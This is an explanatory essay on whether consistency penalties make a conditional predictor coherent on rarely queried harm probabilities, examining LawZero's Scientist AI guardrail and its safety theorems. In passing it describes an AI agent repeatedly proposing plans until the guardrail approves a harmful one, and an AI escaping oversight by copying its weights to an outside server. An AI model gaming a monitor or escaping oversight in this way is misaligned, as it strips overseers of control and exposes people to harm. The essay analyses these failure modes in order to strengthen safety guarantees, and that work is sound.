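# Does coherence trained by a penalty extend to rarely queried conditional probabilities?

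## Conditional predictors, coherence and the penalty that trains it

A conditional probability is the probability of one event given that another has occurred, such as the chance that a road is flooded given a night of heavy rain. A conditional predictor is a neural network that takes two statements, x and y, and estimates the probability that y is true given x. The pair (x, y) is called a conditional query, and Q(y|x) is the predictor Q's answer. If x is empty, the answer is an unconditional probability, written Q(y). LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, which introduces one such design, gives an example in which the input is the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 and the output is 0.05.

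The probability of y given x can be calculated exactly from the joint distribution, a table that assigns a probability to every combination of true and false statements. It is the sum of the entries in which x and y both hold, divided by the sum of the entries in which x holds. But the table for n statements has 2ⁿ entries, so 300 statements need about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Joint distributions with a simple enough structure allow shortcuts. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, want a predictor for statements in ordinary language, mathematics and code, where they treat the exact sum as intractable. They propose to train a network towards the answers the sum would have given. Their target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that result from updating a prior on the data. Such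 a predictor is called amortized because the heavy computation happens during training, and each later query takes one pass through the network.

The drawback is that nothing makes the answers from separate passes consistent. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026), a study of opinions simulated by language models, points out that separate calls to a model create separate contexts, so the axioms of probability do not by themselves make the reports agree. Bengio and colleagues call direct answers "fast and intuitive, but potentially incoherent", and accept that in practice Q will never exactly represent a consistent distribution.

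### Coherence and consistency checks

A set of answers is coherent if a single joint distribution could have produced all of them. Answers can be incoherent even if each looks fine alone. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Query Coherent Projection of Black-Box Conditional Predictions*, describe a case with two variables, illustrated here with made-up numbers. Suppose a predictor gives rain a probability of 0.3 whether or not there is wind, and gives wind a probability of 0.8 if it rains and 0.4 if it does not. The first two answers imply that rain and wind are independent, but the other two imply that wind depends on rain. Independence is symmetric, so no joint distribution fits all four answers.

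The statistician Bruno de Finetti put the same idea earlier in terms of bets. He proved that probabilities are coherent exactly when nobody can combine bets priced at those probabilities into a guaranteed profit. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) uses this theorem to build a training penalty. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) gives the example of a forecaster that assigns each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning the same election. Suppose a bettor sells that forecaster two tickets for 60 cents each, one for each party, and each ticket pays $1 if its party wins. The bettor collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1.

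To test coherence in full, one would have to search for a joint distribution that fits every answer, which brings back the enormous table. Researchers therefore test small groups of queries. A consistency check is such a group, together with a law of probability that its answers must satisfy. Paleka and colleagues use ten kinds. The one that matters most here is the product rule:

Q(a and b) = Q(a) · Q(b|a)

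The residual is the amount by which the answers break the law. For the product rule,

r = Q(a) · Q(b|a) − Q(a and b)

If a predictor gives Q(a) = 0.2, Q(b|a) = 0.5 and Q(a and b) = 0.13, then r = 0.10 − 0.13 = −0.03.

A model can satisfy one law of probability by construction and still break another. *On the Conditioning Consistency Gap in Conditional Neural Processes* (2026) concerns networks that read a set of observed points and predict the values at new ones. Many of them predict several new points by multiplying separate predictions together. Dropping a point from the product leaves the other predictions unchanged, so these models automatically obey the law for marginal probabilities. But the product also implies that learning the value at one new point should not change the prediction at another. When the network receives that value as an observation, its prediction at the other point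 generally does change, so the two ways of computing the same conditional probability disagree.

### From residuals to a training penalty

Training turns residuals into a penalty. At each step a program draws some checks, runs the predictor on the queries in them and computes the residuals. The sampling distribution, π, gives the probability of drawing each check. The consistency loss is the average squared residual under π:

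consistency loss = average of r² over checks drawn from π

Designers multiply this penalty by a weight they choose and add it to a data-fitting loss, which penalises the predictor for giving low probability to the recorded data. Suppose the data pin down Q(a) = 0.2 and Q(a and b) = 0.1, but no record bears directly on b given a. The data-fitting loss then leaves Q(b|a) free, and the product-rule check pulls it to 0.5. The penalty thus carries information from answers supported by data to answers the data don't directly cover.

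The split between the two losses is partly a convention. Richardson (2024), in *A Unified Theory of Probabilistic Modeling, Dependence, and Inconsistency*, shows that many standard loss functions measure the inconsistency of a suitably chosen model, so a poor fit is also an inconsistency, between the predictor and the data. Bengio and colleagues build on that work. They require an objective whose only minimum is the Bayesian posterior, but they don't commit to a formula for it. In their safety analysis, the objective is an average of per-query losses under π.

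### Two kinds of rarity

A query can be rare in two unrelated ways. It is rarely queried if π gives it little or no weight, and it has a rare condition if the event x is improbable, however often the query appears in training. For example, the chance that a ship's cook is left-handed, given that today is a weekday, has a very common condition but will probably never appear in any training run. A designer could include the chance of bankruptcy within five years, given a lottery jackpot, in every batch, even though its condition is very rare.

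A rarely queried conditional may involve a large contradiction and carry a large penalty, but training almost never computes that penalty. If π gives a check a weight of one in a billion, a run that draws a hundred million checks will most likely miss it. Wu and colleagues make the limiting case explicit for their own measure, the average disagreement between a predictor's answers and the best-fitting joint distribution. An average of zero guarantees agreement only on queries with positive weight.

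A rare condition causes trouble even when training draws the check constantly. Let a be an unusual action, with Q(a) = 0.0001 and Q(a and harm) = 0.00005. Together these imply a probability of harm given a of 0.00005 / 0.0001 = 0.5. Suppose the predictor, asked directly, gives 0.01. One route makes the action as dangerous as a coin toss, and the other makes it fifty times safer. Yet the residual is

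r = 0.0001 × 0.01 − 0.00005 = −0.000049

and its square is about 2.4 in a billion. The reason is plain once the residual is rewritten as Q(a) multiplied by the gap between the stated and the implied conditional. The gap here is 0.49, and the factor Q(a) shrinks it ten-thousandfold before the squaring even starts. For any condition with a probability below 0.001, the squared residual stays under one in a million whatever the predictor answers, provided that Q(a and harm) does not exceed Q(a). An average squared residual of one in a million would look like excellent training.

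Comparing logarithms removes the factor. The difference between ln(0.000001) and ln(0.00005) is about 3.9 in size, exactly the difference between ln(0.01) and ln(0.5), and Q(a) has dropped out. The effect on training is drastic. If each answer could move on its own, with the others held fixed, the squared logarithmic residual would push the log-odds of the faulty conditional about 80 billion times harder than the plain squared residual does. (The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), the scale on which such networks usually compute.)

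The plain squared penalty also favors what may be the wrong correction. The two obvious ways to fix the contradiction are to raise the conditional from 0.01 to 0.5 or to lower Q(a and harm) from 0.00005 to 0.000001. On the log-odds scale, the plain squared penalty pushes about fifty times harder toward the second fix than the first. If the joint estimate was correct, training then restores coherence by removing the evidence of harm, unless the data-fitting loss keeps that estimate from falling. The logarithmic penalty pushes about equally toward both fixes.

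Some penalties that use a logarithm don't help. Paleka and colleagues score a violation by the profit a trader could guarantee against a market maker with a logarithmic pricing rule. This score is more sensitive near 0 and 1. For a statement and its negation, answers of 0.5 and 0.6 score about 0.010, while 0.89 and 0.01 score about 0.057, though both sums miss 1 by 0.1. But a bet on harm given a is void if a never happens, and the trader's other gains in that case are at most 0.00015, so the guaranteed profit can't exceed that. Their threshold for a failed check is 0.01, so the contradiction between 0.5 and 0.01 would pass.

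Logarithmic residuals grow without limit as an answer approaches zero, and a disagreement between one in a billion and one in ten million produces a larger residual than one between 0.01 and 0.5, so evaluators usually clip extreme answers. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) measures residuals in log-odds, reasoning that a move from 1% to 2% deserves as much attention as one from 33% to 50%, but first raises answers below 0.01 to 0.01 and lowers those above 0.99 to 0.99. This is sensible for Potash's test items, whose target probabilities all lie between 0.1 and 0.9. In the example of the unusual action, the same clipping would set both sides of the product rule to 0.01, making the residual zero.

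### A predictor as a safety device

These details matter most for Scientist AI, a proposed non-agentic system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) suggests using it as a guardrail that estimates the probability that another system's proposed action causes harm, and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. The 2026 version also applies the rule to the predictor's own answers. It withholds an answer if the estimated log-odds of harm are higher with the answer released than with it withheld, by at least a set threshold. On that scale, mistakenly estimating 0.01 instead of 0.5 is an error of 4.6, which could easily change whether the answer is withheld. Harm queries tend to be rare in both senses. The dangerous cases involve unusual actions in very specific circumstances, so the condition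 is improbable, and there are too many combinations of action and circumstance for training to sample more than a tiny fraction. The 2026 design reserves a minimum share of π for harm queries as a class, but a particular query could still receive almost none of it. LawZero (2026), the Montreal organisation behind the project, announced in July a donation of computing resources from Nvidia for training and evaluating core components at scale.

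### Coherence is not accuracy

The Bayesian posterior is coherent, so a predictor that matched it everywhere would be coherent too. The reverse does not hold. Consider a predictor that answers 0.5 to every query. It has learned nothing, and it passes seven of the ten checks that Paleka and colleagues use:

| Check | Law | With every answer 0.5 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Q(a) + Q(not a) = 1 | 1 and 1 | passes |
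| Paraphrase | Q(a) = Q(a reworded) | 0.5 and 0.5 | passes |
| Consequence | Q(a) ≤ Q(b) if a implies b | 0.5 and 0.5 | passes |
| And-or | Q(a) + Q(b) = Q(a or b) + Q(a and b) | 1 and 1 | passes |
| And | Q(a and b) is at most the smaller of Q(a) and Q(b), and at least Q(a) + Q(b) − 1 | 0.5, within 0 to 0.5 | passes |
| Or | Q(a or b) is at least the larger of Q(a) and Q(b), and at most their sum | 0.5, within 0.5 to 1 | passes |
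| Total probability | Q(a) = Q(a given b) · Q(b) + Q(a given not b) · (1 − Q(b)) | 0.5 and 0.5 | passes |
| But | Q(a or b) = Q(a) + Q(b and not a) | 0.5 and 1 | fails |
| Product rule | Q(a) · Q(b given a) = Q(a and b) | 0.25 and 0.5 | fails |
| Chained product rule | Q(a) · Q(b given a) · Q(c given a and b) = Q(a and b and c) | 0.125 and 0.5 | fails |

A small change repairs the failures. The predictor treats each basic statement as a separate fair coin toss, so it assigns 0.25 to two of them being true together and 0.125 to three, and it calculates every other answer on the same assumption. It then passes all ten checks and any other possible coherence check, although it contains no more information about which statements are true than it did before. Only the data-fitting loss penalizes it.

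Residuals do give some information about accuracy. If two ways of computing the same probability give different answers, at least one answer is wrong, and Potash notes that the size of the disagreement is a lower limit on their combined error. Computing this limit doesn't require knowing the true probability. However, the residual can be zero when both methods give the same wrong answer, and a large residual doesn't show which answer is less accurate. In Potash's tests of seven language models, the direct answer was usually worse for one model, and the answer assembled from parts was usually worse for some others.

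A designer who has trained a predictor until its consistency loss is small knows something about how consistent its answers are on the checks that training sampled. The question is what the designer can infer about queries that training rarely or never sampled, such as the probability of a rare harm after an unusual action. The answer is important for a verifier, a procedure that must prove a bound on harm from stated assumptions about the predictor.

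One view, supported by LawZero's formal argument, is that trained coherence extends well enough to rarely queried conditional probabilities, because a predictor with a low loss could let a serious harm through only if its errors were coordinated in an improbable way. Sceptics of the penalty hold that an average over sampled checks cannot show that an answer is coherent when that answer barely affects the average. Others would build coherence into the model by deriving every answer from one joint distribution, so that even answers to rare queries could not contradict the rest.

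## The case that trained coherence is good enough for safety

In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, LawZero's scientific director Yoshua Bengio said that developers who can build honesty into an AI can get safety from that honesty. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* develops this idea mathematically. LawZero's press release, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), presents the paper as a formal safety case, but Bengio and colleagues describe their two arguments as semi-formal. According to the accuracy argument, a predictor with enough data and computation will approach the Bayesian posterior even on queries that were never sampled in training. According to the safety argument, the predictor may still be wrong in many places, but the harms covered by the argument require a long series of matching errors, which training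 is very unlikely to produce by accident. If both arguments hold, more training will shrink a contradiction among rarely queried conditional probabilities, and until then the contradiction will probably do no serious harm on its own.

### A correct answer for every query

Let P(y|x) be the posterior's answer to a query, and let J be the training objective, which measures how far a predictor is from the posterior. J must be zero only for the posterior, so it is positive for the coherent coin-toss predictor described earlier and for any predictor that gets even one obscure query wrong.

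An average over sampled queries can meet this requirement only if every answer affects the average. A designer could do this by listing all the queries and giving them weights of one half, one quarter, one eighth and so on, but the fortieth query would then have a weight below one trillionth. Real training runs stop before J reaches zero, so the objective alone would barely constrain the fortieth answer.

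Choosing the posterior as the target helps with rare cases. In ordinary machine learning, these are hard because examples are scarce, and no amount of computation can supply the missing ones. But the prior and the dataset together determine P(y|x) for any condition they don't rule out, including actions that nobody has ever taken. The answer may be uncertain, such as 0.4, but a designer worried about a particular query could in principle work it out with more computation. Because the target needs no further data, Bengio and colleagues conclude that the usual problem of generalizing from training to deployment becomes a problem of optimization. This is only partly right, because the training program estimates J from samples, and the network still has to generalize in the ordinary way to every query outside the sample.

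### How training could reach unseen queries

Shared language is the main reason to expect trained coherence to extend to rarely queried conditional probabilities. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) said that the predictor can generalize to properties of the world it has never seen because people describe them in the same language as the properties it has seen.

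This might work as described in the 2026 paper. Suppose a web page contains the claim that a certain solvent damages the liver. The dataset records only that the claim appears on the page, since the claim could be false. A second trained model, called the Explainer, proposes unobserved statements that might explain the record, and one of them must be that the solvent damages the liver. The predictor has to give that statement a probability, which training adjusts according to how well it helps explain the data. Training therefore adjusts the probabilities of many statements that nobody has verified.

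The same words also appear in paraphrases, translations, denials and reports of measurements. A predictor that gave "damages the liver" a private meaning would have to be more complex to account for all of these, so training should favor the simpler shared meaning. Bengio and colleagues call this semantic anchoring. It is their main support for Assumption 4.11, under which a predictor with enough data and computation will not confidently exclude the intended reading of a statement unless the data rule it out.

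They also require each future event in the model to share its causal mechanism with some past event. A future fire, for example, obeys the same chemistry as past fires. So the probability of harm after an unusual action may depend on mechanisms that training has tested thousands of times in other settings. LawZero compares this to scientific theories, which also carry over to new situations.

This is the best reason to think that coherence on sampled queries will extend to the others. Checks on solvents, doses and ventilation train parts that the network could combine to answer a question about an accident no check mentioned. But anchoring determines what a statement means, not how probable it is. A predictor can understand what it means for a valve to fail after an operator reverses a pump and still answer 0.01 where the posterior gives 0.5. Shared mechanisms have a similar limit, because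 they belong to the causal models that the posterior averages over, and a network that answers in one pass may not reproduce that calculation.

Bengio and colleagues treat these assumptions as engineering premises that would have to be tested in a working system. They suggest asking about the same claim in different words or languages, checking pairs of statements that contradict or imply each other, and comparing "X is true" with "someone said X". They report no such experiments. When an audience member at the 2025 talk asked which part of the program might be hardest, Bengio said that the meanings of unobserved statements might drift. He had arguments that they shouldn't, but could not completely rule it out.

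### Convergence as a premise

None of this yet connects a low training loss with accurate answers in use. Assumption 4.13 makes the connection. Let λ be the deployment distribution, the probabilities with which queries arise once the predictor is in use, and let Qₜ be the predictor after t steps of training. The assumption is that there is an error margin δₜ which shrinks to zero as training continues, such that

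λ(queries where |Qₜ(y|x) − P(y|x)| > δₜ) → 0

The share of deployment queries with an error larger than the margin goes to zero, even though the margin keeps shrinking.

Bengio and colleagues use Assumption 4.13 to prove a property they call epistemic caution, meaning the predictor is rarely confident where the posterior is not. If ρ, a small number in the definition, is 0.02, the predictor fails on a query when it answers below 0.01 although the posterior is above 0.02, or above 0.99 although the posterior is below 0.98. Every such failure involves an error larger than 0.01, so once δₜ falls below 0.01, all the failures are among the queries whose share the assumption sends to zero. This proof of Proposition 4.14 is valid, but Assumption 4.13 takes for granted that sampled training produces accurate answers elsewhere, which a skeptical reader may doubt. The unique minimum of J doesn't guarantee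 this either, because a real run may stall before reaching it and because λ may differ from the sampling distribution π.

Bengio and colleagues concede in Remark 4.15 that, after any finite amount of training, the predictor may still be overconfident on some improbable queries. They compare this to established scientific theories failing when experiments reached conditions nobody had tested before. Training makes such queries rarer, but the number of failures also depends on how many queries the system answers. If one query in ten million is a failure and the system answers a million a day, it will fail about once every ten days. The failures may also be concentrated among queries about dangerous actions. If failures make up 0.1% of all queries and queries about dangerous actions make up 0.05%, the predictor could be wrong about every dangerous action.

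The deployment distribution can also change in response to the predictor. An AI agent might keep proposing plans until the guardrail approves one. Even if each harmful plan has only a one in a thousand chance of passing, an agent that tries a thousand of them will on average get one approved, and the predictor will have underestimated that plan's danger. Assumption 4.13 uses a single λ that stays fixed as Qₜ improves. Bengio acknowledged in the talk that designers must also prevent agents from exploiting weaknesses in the guardrail, and the 2026 paper excludes adversarial queries from its scope.

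Another problem is that the assumption measures errors as differences between probabilities, whereas the guardrail uses log-odds. If the posterior gives a catastrophe a probability of 0.001 and the predictor gives it 0.000001, the difference is less than 0.001, so with a margin of 0.01 it doesn't count as an error. On the log-odds scale the gap is 6.9. The margin eventually shrinks below any fixed size, but designers tolerate only tiny probabilities of catastrophe, so the margin takes longest to become small enough for those cases.

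### Why isolated errors might not matter

The accuracy argument alone would leave a serious gap, because a harm estimate could, in rare cases, be badly wrong. Bengio argues that one bad estimate is seldom enough for a predictor to gain power over people. He illustrated this in the talk with Go. If only one move in 100 is good enough to beat a strong opponent, and a game takes about 100 moves, a player who chooses at random will find a winning sequence with a probability of 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰. A predictor would likewise have to distort many answers in just the right way, and predictors that do this by chance should be extremely rare.

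The 2026 paper turns this into a theorem. Designers first specify a harmful event H, such as the system's escape from human oversight. A predictor counts as dangerous if deploying it with its own guardrail in place raises the log-odds of H under the posterior P by more than a set amount, compared with deploying a system that withholds every answer.

Bengio and colleagues then sort all possible predictors by their value of J into narrow intervals, called loss bands. One band might contain every predictor with J between 0.30 and 0.31. These predictors are all about equally far from the posterior but make their errors in different places. Two quantities describe how common danger is:

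- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band, counted among randomly initialized networks before training.
- C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make the dangerous share within a band.

Theorem 5.26 states that, at every step of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The proof starts with a single band, where dangerous predictors have a share of at most R_shell before training, and training multiplies that share by at most C_bad. Their share after training is therefore at most C_bad times R_shell, and so is the average over all bands. For example, if dangerous predictors make up at most one in a trillion of any band before training, and training multiplies that share by at most 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most one in a billion. If training could multiply the share by a trillion, the bound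 would be 1, which excludes nothing.

The case for a modest C_bad rests on a limit on training, which may reward the predictor for matching the posterior but never for the effects of its answers on the world. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence-invariance and give a toy example. A number moves one step left or right at each moment, and the probability of a step to the right equals the published prediction, kept between 1/4 and 3/4. A predictor could drive the number to +5 by giving a step to the right a high probability whenever the number is below 5 and a low probability whenever it is above. But if the predictor has to treat left and right symmetrically, any pull toward +5 must come with an equal pull toward −5, and the scheme fails. (A pull toward zero would survive, because zero is its own mirror image.) The design requires this symmetry of the training process, not of every half-trained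 predictor, so training doesn't favor one future over its mirror image. C_bad allows for the possibility that danger still becomes more common because it happens to go along with something that does affect training, such as the size of the gradients.

The argument for a tiny R_shell is that causing harm requires many errors, and few predictors would make them all. In Example 5.31, the predictor serves as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and H is severe harm to many users who were healthy at the start. Bengio and colleagues suppose that this harm requires the guardrail to wrongly approve 100 safety-critical turns with each of 100 users, or 10,000 turns in all. If 1% of the predictors in a band err at any given turn, and the errors are independent, the share that err at all 10,000 is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

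An appendix replaces the multiplication with a geometric argument that treats a predictor's errors as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each query. The loss band fixes the arrow's length, and the arrow's direction shows which queries the errors fall on. If 10,000 of a million dimensions matter for the harm and the arrow points in a random direction, those 10,000 contain 1% of its squared length on average. By the formula in the appendix, the chance that they contain 5% or more is below 10⁻⁸⁹⁰⁰.

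This argument has force against one fear, that a predictor might secretly work toward an elaborate goal. Such a predictor would need thousands of well-placed errors, and training that never rewards the goal does not push it toward them.

### Errors with a common cause

Bengio and colleagues warn that the 1% is illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. R_shell is the true share of dangerous predictors, whatever that is. The theorem therefore does not support the figure of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰, which came entirely from multiplying independent probabilities.

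A network computes all its answers with the same weights, so a single learned error can affect thousands of them. Suppose one predictor in 1,000 has learned to classify replies with a warm tone as harmless, and therefore approves every manipulative turn. The others err independently on 0.9% of turns. The error rate at each turn is still about 1%, as in the example. But the share of predictors that approve all 10,000 turns is now at least one in 1,000, and it would still be at least that high with a million turns.

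The guardrail's rule also allows an even simpler fault, which requires neither a plan nor many separate coincidences. If the predictor's harm estimate ignores whether an output was released or withheld, the difference the guardrail checks is always zero, and with any positive threshold the guardrail never blocks anything. In the chatbot example, it would approve all 10,000 turns just because the predictor has not learned that this sort of reply affects users' health.

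Untrained networks may well be this insensitive, in which case R_shell, the share of such networks in the worst band, would be large. Bengio and colleagues argue that starting all answers near 0.5 is safe because a false reassurance requires a low harm estimate. That would help a guardrail that puts a fixed ceiling on the estimate, but not one that uses differences between estimates. A sharper version of the theorem gives them a better defense, because it weights each band by the chance that training is in it at the time. Bands full of untrained networks then count for little once training is well advanced. However, insensitivity to a few unusual kinds of action could persist much longer if training seldom includes queries about them.

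Supporters of this view argue that a predictor could hardly stay coherent while steering toward harm, because the objective penalizes inconsistent probabilities for statements that paraphrase, imply or contradict each other. This is plausible for a deceptive predictor, which has to keep a false story consistent, but less plausible for one that is honestly mistaken. A predictor that underestimates one mechanism everywhere may still satisfy every law of probability, so consistency checks alone would not correct it.

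### Rare queries and the shape of a loss band

The appendix also says that its geometric argument fails, and dangerous predictors may be common, if the errors that matter lie along "flat" directions, meaning changes to the answers that hardly alter J. Bengio and colleagues raise this as a general caution about neural networks, but it applies directly to rarely queried conditional probabilities, because when π gives a query almost no weight, changing the answer has almost no effect on J.

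In a simple model, J is a sum of squared errors, each multiplied by the query's weight in π, and predictors are drawn uniformly from one loss band. The typical error on a query is then proportional to one over the square root of its weight. A query that training samples a million times less often than another has a typical error a thousand times larger. The arrow therefore leans toward rarely sampled queries instead of pointing in a random direction. If those include the harm queries, the tiny probabilities of the previous example no longer follow. The minimum share of π for harm queries as a class would not rule this out for individual harm queries.

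The model leaves out the links that shared weights create between answers. These links might make errors on neglected queries far smaller than the model suggests, as the argument from language and causal mechanisms predicts. But then the safety argument would depend on the kind of generalization that the accuracy argument assumed, so it would not offer separate protection when that generalization fails.

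### Harms that need one wrong answer

Bengio and colleagues exclude from their paper's scope harms from "honest but uncoordinated mistakes" caused by too little data or computation. But these mistakes are the central case for rarely queried conditionals. A predictor without any hidden goal could put the probability of harm from an unusual action at 0.01, while its other answers imply 0.5, because its training never included that question.

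The theorem also applies to honest mistakes, because a predictor is dangerous if its deployment leads to harm, whatever the cause of its errors. But the reason to think that R_shell is small is gone. If errors are again modelled as a random arrow, and H happens whenever one particular answer is too low by at least twice its typical error, then about 2.3% of predictors will lead to H, whether they answer a million queries or a trillion. If there are 100 different answers of this kind, and any one of them is enough, the share rises to about 90%. A large number of dimensions makes errors rare only when they have to be coordinated. The paper also covers harms that need one very large deviation. An error of ten times the typical size would be almost impossible in this geometry, but that is because a random arrow's errors follow a bell curve, and a trained network's errors may not.

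The project's own material includes harms of this kind. LawZero explains the guardrail with the example of a user who asks whether a series of steps will produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance at 55%, the guardrail estimates a 30% risk that releasing this number will cause harm, and the system withholds it. A single underestimate of that risk would have led the system to release the number. The paper's examples of escape from oversight include copying the system's weights to an outside server. Bengio and colleagues expect even this to require a coordinated pattern of false reassurances, but if the guardrail supervises an agent with access to the weights, one wrongly approved action might be enough.

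Measuring R_shell and C_bad for specific harms would help, but Bengio and colleagues say that neither can be computed directly in practice. R_shell, for instance, depends on randomly initialized networks that already have a low loss, and such networks almost never occur. If there were one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, nobody could find even one by sampling. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching for dangerous predictors within narrow loss bands, perhaps with methods that physicists use to estimate how many states a system has at each energy. Finding many dangerous predictors would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not prove it. For C_bad, researchers could test whether gradients and other quantities that affect training also predict which networks are dangerous.

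### Margins, abstention and explanations

The paper proposes several protections against ordinary errors. The simplest is a safety margin. If designers tolerate a harm probability of up to 0.01, and the predictor's error is at most 0.002, they can release an output only when the estimate is below 0.008. This works when the error limit holds for the query being made. The paper's limit holds for all but a small fraction of queries, and a rarely made query may fall into that fraction. Margins also become unworkable for very small risks. With a tolerated probability of 0.001 and a possible error of 0.01, the system would have to withhold every output because no estimate would be low enough.

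A related idea is to ask a predictor whether the posterior probability of a disaster is below 0.01. This question has a definite answer that enough computation could settle, even though the disaster itself is uncertain. Bengio argued that a predictor with enough training on such questions may fail to reveal something it has learned, but that people can trust it when it is confident. An operator could then block any action unless the predictor is confident that the probability of disaster is below the threshold. However, the guarantee applies in the limit of unlimited data and computation, and a question about the probability of a rare harm is at least as unusual as a question about the harm itself.

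Abstention has a similar weakness. Bengio and colleagues recommend withholding an output when uncertainty is large, but this doesn't protect people when the predictor is confident in a risk estimate, such as 0.01, that is too low. For future work, they list a separate estimator of the error in the predicted risk, which would let the guardrail be stricter where the risk estimates are poor.

The run-time use of the Explainer is more promising. Before answering, the system can have the Explainer propose relevant intermediate statements, ask the predictor about each, and average over the possibilities. Suppose the action a is to pour one industrial cleaner into a tank that contains another, and the predictor's direct estimate of harm is 0.01. The Explainer proposes the statement z, that the mixture gives off a toxic gas. The predictor gives z a probability of 0.6 after this action, and puts the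 probability of harm at 0.8 with the gas and at 0.01 without it. The combined estimate is

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.484

The system has replaced one answer that received little training with three that may be closer to what it was trained on. A designer could also compare 0.484 with the direct answer of 0.01. The large gap would reveal a contradiction on the important query when its answer is needed, however rarely π had sampled that query.

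The method works only if the Explainer proposes the gas and the predictor gives it a sensible probability. Bengio and colleagues stress that the Explainer saves computation and is not an independent source of truth. Sampling can also miss a dangerous possibility that is improbable. If z has a probability of 0.001 and the system samples 100 scenarios, there is a 90% chance that z is false in all of them, so the combined estimate leaves out the danger completely. In the tests by Potash described earlier, answers assembled from parts were also usually less accurate than direct ones for some models. Still, checking the actual query gives information that no average over training queries can give.

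### Safety in the limit

Bengio and colleagues offer a simpler argument for readers who don't accept that C_bad is small. As training continues indefinitely, the predictor approaches the posterior, so the risk of using the predictor with its guardrail approaches that of using the posterior with the same guardrail. This result doesn't depend on loss bands or coordinated errors, but it does require the convergence assumed in Assumption 4.13, and it doesn't establish how much training is enough.

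It also requires the posterior itself to be safe, which Bengio and colleagues list as a separate assumption. The guardrail checks outputs one at a time, so many small risks can add up. Suppose it blocks any output that raises the log-odds of a disaster by 0.01 or more, and each output raises them by just under that. If the increases add, the log-odds rise by almost 10 after 1,000 outputs, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000. A one-in-a-million risk becomes a risk of about 2%, even though the guardrail worked as intended and every estimate was correct. The paper mentions a total risk budget spread over all releases as a possible remedy and leaves the details to later work.

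*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, an undated forum post on the wider proposal, questions the posterior for another reason. It argues that passively collected data show which events occur together, but that a system can't work out which causes which without making causal assumptions or acting on the world. A commenter replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, because causes generally precede effects and people are usually right in the causal language they use. The 2026 design includes such assumptions in its prior over causal models. Where the data don't settle the causes, the posterior should remain uncertain and the guardrail should tend to withhold the output. The objection is strongest where the prior confidently favors the wrong cause. Because guardrail queries are about an output's effects, a predictor could then match the posterior exactly, pass every consistency check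 and still underestimate the harm.

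## The case that a small average loss cannot vouch for a rare query

Both of LawZero's arguments depend on premises about how training behaves. Sceptics of the penalty ask what follows from the consistency loss alone. Call that loss L, and suppose training has reduced it to one in a million. Simple arithmetic shows that a loss this small limits the error on common checks but implies nothing about the rarest ones.

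### What a loss of one in a million allows

Take all the checks whose residual is larger than some size t, and let s be their total probability under π. Together they add at least s · t² to the average, and the average is L, so

s ≤ L / t²

By Markov's inequality, if L is one in a million, at most one check in 10,000 has a residual above 0.1, and at most one in 100 has a residual above 0.01. For residuals above 0.001 the limit is 1, which excludes nothing. The inequality also doesn't show which checks have the large residuals. If checks on unusual actions make up one in 10,000 of the checks drawn from π, every one of them could have a residual of 0.1 with the same L.

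A single check that training draws with probability p adds p · r² to the average, so

|r| ≤ √(L / p)

A check with a probability of 0.0001 can therefore have a residual as large as 0.1. At a probability of one in a million, the limit is 1. The product rule can never be off by more than 1, because both of its sides lie between 0 and 1, so at that probability the limit doesn't constrain the predictor's answer at all.

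Rare conditions make this worse because of the factor Q(a) in the product-rule residual. If Q(a) is 0.0001, a gap of 0.1 between the stated and the implied conditional produces a residual of only 0.00001, and the loss has to be far smaller to exclude it:

| Probability of the check under π | Largest residual that L = 10⁻⁶ allows | Loss needed to keep the gap below 0.1 when Q(a) = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
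| 0.01 | 0.01 | 10⁻¹² |
| 0.0001 | 0.1 | 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 0.000001 | 1 | 10⁻¹⁶ |

Logarithmic residuals remove the factor Q(a) but not the factor p. If the mean squared logarithmic residual is one in a million, a check with p = 0.0001 can be off by at most 0.1 in logarithms, or about 11%, which would be a useful guarantee. With the same mean, the two sides of a check with p of one in a billion could still differ by a factor of more than 50 trillion.

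To carry the bound over to the deployment distribution λ, let W be the largest value of λ/π over all checks. Each check then counts at most W times as much in deployment as it did in training, so

mean squared residual under λ ≤ W · L

Suppose harm checks make up 0.1% of training and 10% of deployment, with the same mix of checks inside the class. Then W is 100, and the typical residual in deployment is at most 0.01. But W depends on the single check whose weight increases by the largest factor from π to λ. If an agent keeps proposing one kind of action, a check with a weight of one in a billion under π might have a weight of one in a thousand under λ. W is then at least a million, and the bound is useless. If a check has zero weight under π but not under λ, there is no bound. Assumption 4.13 avoids this difficulty by positing small errors under λ instead of deriving them.

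### From the sampled average to the expected loss

L is an expected value, while a training run gives an average over the checks sampled. The simplest way to relate the two is to test a finished predictor on fresh checks. If 4.6 million fresh checks all had a residual of zero, a developer could be 99% confident that L is below one in a million.

*No-Harm Physics-Informed Inverse Learning with Residual-Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) proves a bound of this kind for physics-informed neural networks. These networks learn to approximate the solution of a differential equation by reducing how far they violate it at sampled points. The bound covers one candidate that the researcher fixes before drawing the test points. A bound that holds for every network that training might have produced also has to account for how many different functions the architecture can represent.

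Without such results, a low training loss might reflect only memorized checks. But they bound L, which the three inequalities above already take as known. Even if the training average matched L exactly, a check with a probability of one in a million could still have a residual of 1.

### Convergence on every query

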